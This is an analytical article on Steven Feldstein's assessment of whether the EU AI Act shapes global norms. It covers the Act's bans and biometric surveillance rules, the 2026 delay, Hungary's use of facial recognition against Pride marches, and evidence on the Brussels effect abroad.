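# Steven Feldstein on the EU AI Act and whether European AI rules set global norms

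## Feldstein's question and the law he was assessing

Steven Feldstein is an American political scientist who studies how governments use digital technology to watch, censor and control people. He directs the Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In 2023 he asked whether the European Union's AI Act, the first general law on artificial intelligence, would change how the rest of the world treats the technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the act in April 2021. It was still a draft when Feldstein wrote about it, and it entered into force in August 2024.

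Feldstein's question concerns global norms, which are shared expectations among states and companies about acceptable conduct, whether or not they are law. A city that drops a facial recognition contract because such systems have become disreputable is following a norm, even if no statute forbids the purchase. European rules could therefore matter abroad even if no foreign parliament copied them. A country could also pass similar laws while its police carried on as before.

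### From surveillance research to the AI Act

Feldstein worked in government before becoming a researcher. He was counsel to the US Senate's foreign relations committee, then director of policy at the US Agency for International Development, and, under President Obama, a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's bureau for democracy and human rights. In 2019 he released an index of which countries use AI surveillance, a term that covers facial recognition, smart or safe cities, smart policing and social media monitoring. His 2021 book *The Rise of Digital Repression* won the Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order.

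European law first appears in Feldstein's work as a side issue, in his essay *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022). The essay is mainly about what he calls swing states, weak democracies and hybrid regimes that are partly open but have weak checks on government. These countries were buying surveillance tools before anyone had settled the rules for using them. Feldstein reviewed the rules then being drafted and found most of them too abstract, with little on how to implement them. He thought the human rights language in UNESCO's draft ethics recommendations was surprisingly robust. The UN's human rights office had called for a moratorium on the sale and use of the riskiest systems. National strategies were weaker. Feldstein cited a Global Partners Digital review, which found that few of them discussed human rights at any length, though they covered competitiveness in detail. He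 also reported some experts' worry that talk of "AI ethics", as opposed to human rights law, lets states and companies profess concern without accepting any legally enforceable duty.

Feldstein's essay mentions the AI Act twice, first in a forecast. Campaigners wanted lawmakers to prohibit whole categories of technology, such as biometric surveillance tools. In May 2022, Feldstein thought milder restrictions were more likely, such as requiring court authorisation or limiting how long the police may keep data. The final law contains some prohibitions and some milder restrictions.

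The second mention is about China. Beijing was moving quickly to write its own rules, on everything from online algorithms to ethical principles, and Feldstein expected this to give it substantial sway over global rules for AI surveillance, at the expense of human rights. He cautiously named the AI Act and a parallel effort at the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation with more members than the EU) as "potential avenues" for democracies to counterbalance that push. The Act was only one item on a longer list. Feldstein also wanted governments to assess the human rights impact of surveillance systems before using them, and a standing international body on surveillance that would exclude governments with bad records.

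Feldstein's list of swing states, in the essay's appendix, includes seven EU members, among them Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria. The AI Act is binding law for those governments, so it might restrain them even if European rules have no influence abroad.

By the following spring, Feldstein had written a whole paper on the Act. *Evaluating Europe’s Push to Enact AI Regulations* (2023), subtitled "How Will This Influence Global Norms?", appeared in the academic journal *Democratization*. Carnegie dates it to 27 April 2023. The journal later included it in a special issue on AI, which Cupać, Schopmans and Tuncer-Ebetürk introduced in *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024).

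In his summary, Feldstein treats the EU's effort as a case of norm-building and diffusion, in which someone formulates a standard of conduct and others either adopt it or don't. He offers two perspectives on how this might go. The first is that the EU has a first-mover advantage, because governments that want to regulate AI but have no template can use the EU's. The second is that AI is a new technology in which countries feel they have to catch up to stay competitive, which can make them reluctant to regulate it or to take its effects on democracy and human rights seriously.

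Both considerations can be true, because being first affects which model a government picks once it has decided to regulate, while competition affects whether it decides to regulate at all. The EU's model could therefore be the most popular one and still have little influence, if few governments want binding rules.

### Why Europe wanted to write the rules

In its one-line description of Feldstein's article, Carnegie presents Europe's norm-building as an effort to have "EU priorities" reflected in how the world governs AI. On this account, the EU wanted both to protect its own residents and to help write rules that others might otherwise write without it.

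Other accounts from the same years agree and add an economic motive. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, a comparison of EU and US policy written when the Act was newly proposed, places it within a wider pursuit of "digital sovereignty". EU institutions have never defined that phrase clearly or used it consistently, but it roughly means keeping the ability to decide one's own long-term social and economic future. The main threat to that ability was the dominance of American and Chinese technology companies. The proposal's reach fits this aim, since it covered anyone who placed an AI system on the EU market, wherever they were based, and any system whose output people used inside the EU.

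Cupać and colleagues describe a "race to AI regulation" alongside the race to build the technology. They draw on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who distinguishes an American model that leaves most decisions to the market, a Chinese model built around state control, and a European model built around rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, its public guide to the law, says the Act addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the AI Office, which the Commission set up to oversee the law, has an adviser for international affairs whose job includes working towards common approaches with other countries.

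These motives can conflict. A foreign government might adopt the Act's categories and paperwork, which would suit European companies, but leave out its limits on police surveillance. Trade officials in Brussels could count that as a success, but it would be close to a failure by the standard of Feldstein's 2022 essay, which was about limiting abuses.

### The four levels of risk

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI rather than the underlying techniques. It imposes few duties on face-matching software that unlocks a phone for its owner, but it bans police, with exceptions, from using similar software to pick people out of a crowd in real time. The European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

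At the top is unacceptable risk, which covers the prohibited practices. There are now nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
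- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people who have not consented

Several of these bans have conditions or exceptions that matter a good deal in practice, above all those on biometric surveillance.

The next level is high-risk systems, which the Act allows only if their makers and users meet duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product already regulated under EU product safety law, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. That list includes scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit, and remote biometric identification where the Act does not ban it. Annex III matters more for Feldstein's subject because it covers much of the surveillance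 that remains legal in the EU.

Below that, limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules. For instance, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, which is most AI, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no obligations for it.

### From the 2021 proposal to the dates now in force

The Commission's proposal went to the two bodies that make EU law, the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments. The Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, two months after Feldstein's article, and negotiators reached a political deal on 9 December 2023. Some accounts, including *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, give that as the date the Act passed, but the Act is dated 13 June 2024. The EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

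After the Act entered into force, its rules were to apply in stages, with the last due in August 2027. The first eight bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, but the rules for high-risk systems were delayed because the harmonised standards for them were late. A harmonised standard is a detailed specification that the EU recognises as meeting the law's requirements, so a company can show that it complies by following one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

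So the European Commission proposed a delay. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November, set out amendments to the Act. Lawmakers dealt with them in under eight months, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. The Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the law is dated 8 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. That was less than a week before the duties for the uses listed in Annex III would have begun to apply.

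The dates below combine the European Parliament's timeline with FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
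| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Rules for AI components of the EU's own large IT systems, mostly border and migration databases |

The last two rows deserve attention from anyone who shares Feldstein's concerns. The longest grace periods go to the state.

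The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their own authorities, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also loosens some duties. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support such understanding. It is stricter than the original in one respect, adding the ninth ban in response to the spread of "nudification" apps.

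Critics doubt that it changed much. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In her view, Brussels only gained time. She also notes that politicians promoted the amendments as a way to cut burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. This reflects the second of Feldstein's two considerations, the fear of falling behind, inside the EU. It is hard to say how far that fear drove the decision, because the missing standards would have justified some delay on their own.

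The delay weakens the first-mover advantage. A government looking for a template in December 2026 can study nearly two years of European bans, but it cannot yet see how the high-risk rules for policing, hiring or credit work, because they do not apply for another year. Feldstein's 2022 complaint that AI governance lacked detail about implementation fits the AI Act even though the law is long and specific, because the high-risk rules were delayed while the even more detailed material needed to implement them remained unfinished.

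### What the draft lacked

Any judgement of Feldstein's assessment must allow for how much the text changed after April 2023. The Commission's proposal banned four practices: manipulation by subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. The final law extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added four bans close to Feldstein's field: individual crime prediction, scraping faces for databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and biometric sorting by protected characteristics. It also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The proposal had no such requirement, though Feldstein had asked for something very similar in 2022.

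The largest addition concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission wrote its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and sorted AI systems by their intended use. Language models fitted none of the levels well, because the same model can draft a letter, screen job applicants or summarise a police file. The Council and the Parliament therefore added a separate chapter, which, according to the European Parliament's timeline, regulates these models by their capabilities. All makers of these models must publish a summary of their training material, and makers of the most capable ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

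This chapter matters for the question of global norms because it changed who the law applies to. The proposal targeted the makers and users of particular applications, including the cameras and policing software that Feldstein had tracked for years. The final law also binds a few companies, most of them American, that sell much the same model worldwide.

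## What the AI Act bans and allows in biometric surveillance and other high-risk uses

Feldstein's 2022 forecast about police use of facial recognition was largely right, because lawmakers required a court's permission rather than banning it outright. He did not foresee the four bans they added in areas close to his field, but three of them still allow some police use.

His forecast was also safer than it looks. The Commission's 2021 draft already let police use live facial recognition in exceptional cases with approval from a judge or similar body, according to a news article from that year reposted as techyes' *Eu ai regulation proposal social credit ban biometric surveillance exceptions*. It was unclear whether anyone could make the law stricter. Bird & Bird's *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition* reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked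 for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places, in any context. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, called this "the necessary starting point if we want to preserve our freedoms". The Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions for live identification, but the member states' governments got them restored in the final negotiations.

### Live identification by police

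Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 amendments left the rules on live identification alone. Article 5 bans police from doing it in real time in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

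- finding missing people, or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking and sabotage, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

The police can use live identification only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and a state can allow less than the Act does or nothing at all. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which must be satisfied that the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people it targets. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation but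 must request it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and cannot take a decision that harms someone based on a match alone.

The ban usually described as "a ban on live facial recognition" covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law instead. Unlike the other bans in Article 5, it covers only use, so a company can still build and sell the system.

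### Searching recorded footage

Police more often want to identify someone in an existing recording. The Act treats this as a high-risk use under Article 26, with looser rules than for live identification.

| | Live identification | Searching recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific criminal offence |
| Who approves | A court or independent authority | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
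| Latest time to ask | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours |
| When police need no approval | Never | For the first identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts linked to the offence |
| National law required by the Act | Yes | No |
| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification is important because it covers an officer who has a clear picture of an unknown thief and wants a name. Police need approval mainly later, when they already have a suspect and want to trace that person through other footage. Article 26 does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, and police must record each search in the case file.

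The line between live and recorded identification is blurry. The Act counts identification as real-time if it happens "without a significant delay", and it includes short delays so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were recorded.

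The other half of Feldstein's forecast, limits on data retention, was less accurate. Police must delete data when a court refuses permission, but the Act sets no maximum period for keeping the results of lawful searches. Its main rule on storage sets a minimum period, normally requiring users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Limits on retention come mostly from older EU data protection law.

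### The bans Feldstein did not expect

In 2022 Feldstein described American agencies' wide use of facial recognition, including software that Clearview AI had built from social media photos. The Act's ban on scraping faces for such databases has no exception for police. The ban's wording covers creating or expanding a database, but it is less clear how it applies to someone who searches an existing one.

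Feldstein's concern about emotion recognition was the Chinese state, which was working with companies on software that claims to read people's emotions. The Act bans such software only in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. Police and border guards, who have the most power over suspects and asylum seekers, can use it under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are weaker than the ban that applies to employers.

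**Biometric categorisation.** Chinese companies had also tested software aimed at Uyghurs that infers ethnicity from face scans. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read narrowly, those words would allow sorting a database of mugshots, but a police force could try to argue that they allow much more.

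**Predictive policing.** The Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. If the software also uses the person's criminal record, the ban may not apply, and the system is then classed as high-risk. Neither the ban nor the list of high-risk police uses includes software that predicts only where crime will happen. For example, Feldstein described a project in Marseille that planned to combine predictive policing with thousands of cameras. If it predicted which streets would have crime, the Act might do little to restrict those predictions.

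Feldstein expected restrictions to be more likely than bans on "whole categories of technology". None of these bans covers a whole category (the one on scraping comes closest), but lawmakers still went further than the conditions on police use that he had in mind.

### The national security exemption

Article 2 exempts AI systems from all these rules if they are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies regardless of who runs the system, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service.

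The governments base their argument on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a camera network that serves both spies and ordinary police is not exempt when the police use it. But a government makes the first judgement about what counts as national security, often in secret, and one that treats protesters or journalists as a security threat has an incentive to claim the exemption.

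### What police, border agencies and courts can use under conditions

Most other sensitive uses by the state are high-risk. For police, the list in Annex III covers lie detectors, judging whether evidence is reliable, profiling people during an investigation, and assessing who is at risk of offending or becoming a victim. A similar list for border and migration agencies includes assessing the security or health risk of people entering a country, helping to decide asylum and visa applications, and identifying people, though not checking travel documents. Annex III also covers AI that helps judges research or interpret facts and law.

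An agency that uses one of these systems must assess its effect on fundamental rights, monitor how it works, report serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee it. The agency cannot use a system that is missing from the EU's database, but the public cannot see the entries for policing, migration and border control.

A system on the list can also be exempt from these duties if its maker decides, under Article 6, that it poses no significant risk. This might be because the system only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. The maker must document that decision and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so the duties still apply to many of the most worrying police tools.

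The 2026 amendments mainly delayed the rules, including for law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also widened permission to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Previously only makers of high-risk systems could do this. Now users of those systems, and makers and users of other AI, can too, under strict conditions. This could help with a problem Feldstein raised in 2022, that facial recognition misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others, but it also allows more organisations to handle the data.

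### The argument over the exceptions

A child's kidnapping shows most clearly why police might need to identify people live. A camera at a railway station could recognise the child or the kidnapper in time for police to act, whereas searching the footage the next day might show only which train they took. Governments can add that a court must approve each use, that the law limits these uses to a fixed list of crimes, and that any country can decline to adopt the exceptions.

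Critics reply that the system has to scan everyone's face to find one. Amnesty International called the lack of a full ban a missed opportunity, and the digital rights group Access Now objected to the gentler treatment of police and migration authorities. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying by technology companies and member states had weakened the law. She also criticised the law for relying on companies to certify themselves, as makers of most Annex III systems will do to show that they comply.

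The kidnapping example justifies some exception, and the safeguards around live identification are fairly demanding on paper. But the example doesn't justify letting police search recorded footage over any offence, however minor, or hide their systems from the public register. Even the narrow exceptions carry a practical risk, because a country that wants to use them needs cameras, software and a database of faces. Once it has those, only the law and someone's willingness to enforce it prevent wider use.

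### Hungary's law on Pride marches

Hungary, one of Feldstein's swing states, gave the Act its first serious test in 2025. On 18 March its parliament amended three laws within 24 hours, without public debate. EDRi's *Legal analysis*, by the campaign network European Digital Rights and its partners, explains that the amendments effectively banned LGBTQ+ demonstrations in the name of protecting children. They made attending one an infraction, a minor offence that carries a fine. They also let the authorities use facial recognition for every kind of infraction, even jaywalking, rather than only for those punishable by detention. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) adds that the state can collect the fines like taxes and that people have no effective way to contest them.

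For infractions, police use an automatic procedure. They send a still image to a system at the state's forensic institute. The system converts the face into a biometric template (a numerical description), compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns codes for the five closest matches. The police pick the one they think is right. The institute's standard procedure requires two experts to agree on a match independently, but the automatic procedure skips this step.

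Whether this breaks the ban in Article 5 depends on whether the identification happens in real time and whether a law that permits it is enough for a breach. EDRi argues that police can connect to the system during a march and identify people within a short time, which would meet the Commission's test for real time, since a marcher may stay for hours. But the system works on single still images that police have already taken. EDRi inferred from the legislation that officers could connect on the spot, and had filed a freedom of information request to check. It also argues that a law permitting live identification breaches the Act, although the ban in Article 5 is on its use. I find EDRi's reading plausible, but evidence of how quickly police actually ran the searches would make it much stronger.

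The second question is whether fining marchers counts as law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of *criminal* offences. Hungarian law classes attending a banned march as an infraction. EDRi answers that EU courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label, and that Hungary's own data protection law counts infraction cases as law enforcement. Organising a banned march is a crime, and the same cameras capture organisers and participants. EDRi's argument is stronger on this question than on the first, because excluding infractions would give people accused of trivial offences less protection against facial recognition than people accused of crimes.

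If the answer to both questions is yes, no exception applies to Hungary. Attending a march is not one of the 16 types of crime, and even organising a banned one carries at most a year in prison. The ban on inferring sexual orientation probably does not apply, because the system only identifies people from their faces. If the searches count as searches of recorded footage, the Act's rules on such searches do not apply yet, so data protection law has to govern them.

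The EU responded mostly with statements. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. By May 2025 the Commission was examining whether Hungary's plan was legal, and 17 member states had backed a statement criticising Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Hungarian EU affairs minister János Bóka replied that there was "no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban". More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway. The ban on live identification was already in force, but the Act's penalties did not apply until August.

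ECNL, an EDRi partner, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people spotted facial recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs, and that the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. A year after the law passed, ECNL still described the use of facial recognition as unchallenged.

Hungary's change of government did more than the AI Act to ease restrictions on Pride. Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and police approved that year's Budapest Pride march, according to the Washington Blade. *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the new government moved in September to amend the law after an EU court ruling. In October, parliament voted to remove the law's anti-LGBTQ+ passages. The vote removes the main ground for banning Pride but does not by itself repeal the power to use facial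 recognition for any infraction, which is in a different law.

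## Whether European AI rules spread through markets and imitation

According to *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe Europe's ability to shape technology rules worldwide through the size of its market, without needing agreement from anyone outside the EU. Companies may follow EU rules in products they sell outside the EU (the de facto effect), and other governments may write EU-style rules into their own law (the de jure effect).

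Both kinds of spread differ from the AI Act's legal reach, and Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists the three separately. An American company that sells a hiring tool in France must follow the Act there, as a French company must. The Act has a de facto effect only if the company also sells the compliant version where the Act doesn't apply, such as in Texas.

The best-known case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil. Crum also sets out Bradford's theory, which has five conditions:

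- a market that companies don't want to lose
- regulators with the expertise and power to make rules work
- a willingness to set strict rules
- "inelasticity", meaning that companies can't easily escape the rules by moving their business elsewhere
- "non-divisibility", meaning that it is difficult or too expensive to make one version for the EU and another for everyone else

Strictness matters because a product that meets the toughest rules usually meets the weaker ones too. If another large market were stricter, companies would build for that market instead. Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". As Crum points out, that was before the EU adopted the final Act, and Bradford's book does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model.

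### Feldstein's verdict

Feldstein was more cautious. He weighed two considerations, the EU's head start and other countries' fear of falling behind. Both concern governments rather than what companies find cheapest, so they apply mainly to the de jure effect.

His earlier writing also suggests that he did not expect markets to spread AI rules. In the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2022), he called on democracies to define norms for responsible AI use and form coalitions of like-minded states, diplomacy that would be unnecessary under Bradford's theory.

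### Whether companies need the European market

The most detailed forecast came from Charlotte Siegmann, an economist at Oxford, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they examined the Commission's draft and tentatively expected parts of it to spread through both markets and imitation.

They thought most large companies would stay in the EU because the market is big and multinationals that also sell elsewhere serve much of it. They expected demand for some products to hold up even if compliance made them more expensive or less capable. Some customers might even pay more for a compliant product because they see compliance as a sign that they can trust it.

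This is convincing for a company like Microsoft, but much less so for one that sells camera software only to police forces in its own region. Crum adds that AI, unlike most of the internet economy, may not end up concentrated in a few giants. In that case, fewer of the important companies will have a large European business to protect.

### Whether one product is cheaper than two

A company that stays in the EU still has to choose whether to sell its European version elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would depend largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. If the EU requires a change to something fundamental, the company would have to maintain two separate systems to offer a different version elsewhere. If the EU requires only a label or a form, the company can leave it out elsewhere at little cost.

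They expected a de facto effect for some high-risk products, especially medical devices, some worker-management systems, certain legal technology and some biometric categorisation systems. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and various government uses, where markets tend to be more regional. The requirements they thought most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

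High-risk products made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so the high-risk rules would not affect most AI even if all makers of those products followed them worldwide.

Software that looks for tumours in lung scans, for example, can be sold in the EU only if its maker tests its accuracy, builds in logging and designs it so that a doctor can overrule it. After that, removing the logging for Brazilian hospitals would save the maker little and create a second version to test and maintain. Brazilian hospitals probably want the accurate version anyway. The EU's AI rules could therefore plausibly shape the software sold in Brazil, but their effect would be hard to measure because EU law on medical devices already required some of this work.

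The maker of software that compares faces in CCTV footage with a police database might also sell the same tested, logged version everywhere. But the safeguards that matter most to the person on camera, such as the need for a court's approval, are duties of the police, and a police force outside the EU that buys the software doesn't take them on. Even the ban on live identification covers only use, so a European company can export a system that police at home are not allowed to use.

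Siegmann and Anderljung saw a small chance that the ban would influence products abroad by shaping norms. That mechanism is closer to Feldstein's question than to Bradford's theory because it works through reputation rather than cost.

Whether European rules will spread is hardest to settle for general-purpose models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report two opposing arguments. Christoph argues that companies can divide AI compliance by market more easily than they could divide GDPR compliance. Under the GDPR, they had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and had no reason to keep weaker ones running elsewhere. With AI, they can use the same model everywhere and change the paperwork for each market. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models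 apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would be expensive.

Each is right about a different kind of duty. A company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is unlikely to train a separate model without that safeguard for customers in Asia. A confidential file for a European regulator doesn't help those customers, but anyone in the world can read the public summary of training material once the company has published it for the EU.

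There is little direct evidence so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model providers still use the GDPR's terminology, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces" in their privacy documents. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly. This is weak evidence against a de facto effect, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only about three months when the study came out, and most changes to a model would not show up in a privacy policy.

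Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected this unevenness in 2022. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he wrote that the rules with the most reach abroad would be those for high-risk AI in products, those for high-risk AI in human services, and the transparency requirements. He would call this influence a Brussels effect only if the EU set the world's standard alone. Engler concluded that the impact would vary widely between sectors and that Europe would not set a comprehensive international standard by itself. His sector-by-sector view fits the tumour detector and the police software better than a single forecast for the whole Act does.

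### Which governments have followed

Siegmann and Anderljung gave four reasons why a government might copy the Act. It might think the rules are good, encounter them in international negotiations, want to make things easier for companies that already comply with them, or face pressure through trade rules. They thought copying was especially likely among the EU's close trading partners, and more likely in China than in the US, though they did not expect China to copy protections for individuals against the state.

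The third reason links the two effects. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how Guatemalan companies might comply to keep selling to the EU, then lobby their own government to impose the same standards on competitors that don't export. That requires a fair number of companies that sell AI to Europe, which is a lot to expect of a small economy.

So far, few governments have followed the EU's approach. The table draws mostly on a survey by Anda Bologa for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), with later events added.

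| Country | What it did | Relation to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Began incorporating the Act into national law | Direct adoption |
| Peru | Passed two AI laws | Similar design, weak oversight |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Similar risk levels; lawmakers softened some high-risk rules after industry objected |
| Canada | Considered a bill from 2022; it died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended | Similar approach, never became law |
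| South Korea | Passed a law in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Some shared language, much lighter duties |
| Vietnam | Passed a law in December 2025 | Also sorts AI by risk |
| Switzerland | Chose targeted changes to existing laws | Follows the Council of Europe's AI convention instead |
| UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand | Relied mainly on guidance, voluntary frameworks or existing law | Little direct borrowing |

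Norway is the clearest case of adoption, but it is poor evidence for the Brussels effect because it belongs to the EU's single market through a treaty under which it adopts much of the EU's market law.

South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's but does not copy it. It uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, and its category of "high-impact" systems is similar to the EU's high-risk one. But developers of those systems only have to file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. The law lacks the EU's outright bans. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000, whereas the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Korean law also came with tax breaks and research funds to help domestic AI companies grow. It combines Feldstein's two considerations by using European vocabulary in a law whose main purpose is to help the country catch up.

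Sorting AI by risk is weak evidence that a country copied the EU, because it is an obvious way to regulate a technology with both trivial and dangerous uses. Better evidence would be the same unusual definitions, the same list of bans, or a record of lawmakers working from the EU text. Vietnam's risk levels alone don't meet that standard. Brazil's bill comes closer, and Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile as another example of substantial emulation. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues described both countries as still legislating.

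They examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer. They looked for provisions on serious-risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious-incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

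The spread of the term "general-purpose AI" can also indicate EU influence, since Schwab and colleagues credit the AI Act with introducing it as a regulatory concept. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they found do not define it. Many governments are therefore addressing the same problems as the EU but show little sign of copying its solution into enforceable law. The study does not cover rules on policing or hiring as such, where copying could be more common.

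Bologa reports several explanations for the weak response. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, argues that the Act is too complicated to serve as a template because it combines product safety checks, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes. Companies also bear much of the cost of the Act before they launch a product, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release a product and then monitor it. Bologa thinks a scandal could still change the response, since a government that suddenly needed a law would have the EU's available to copy. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, also expects the Act to have some influence, though perhaps less than the GDPR had.

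### American pressure and European delay

The Act's reception abroad has also changed since Feldstein wrote. After Donald Trump's re-election, Crum writes, the US government aligned itself closely with the interests of American technology companies and pushed back against enforcement of EU digital rules. Some European companies and politicians also wanted relief, and by mid-2025 the Commission was considering a pause. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and all the EU's members backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain declined to sign. The statement echoed many of the Act's concerns but did not name it as a source.

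Bradford (2025) called the American retreat a blow, partly because it undermined earlier cooperation with the EU, but also an opportunity for Europe to lead. Her argument works if other governments want strict rules and lack a sponsor, but less well if they also worry about losing investment or about a trade dispute with Washington.

Governments can also look outside the EU for a template. The US has no federal AI law, but more than 28 states had passed some form of AI legislation by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all. California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that it centres on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", neither of which has a direct counterpart in EU law. A government worried mainly about those models could copy California's law without adopting the EU's long list of high-risk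 uses.

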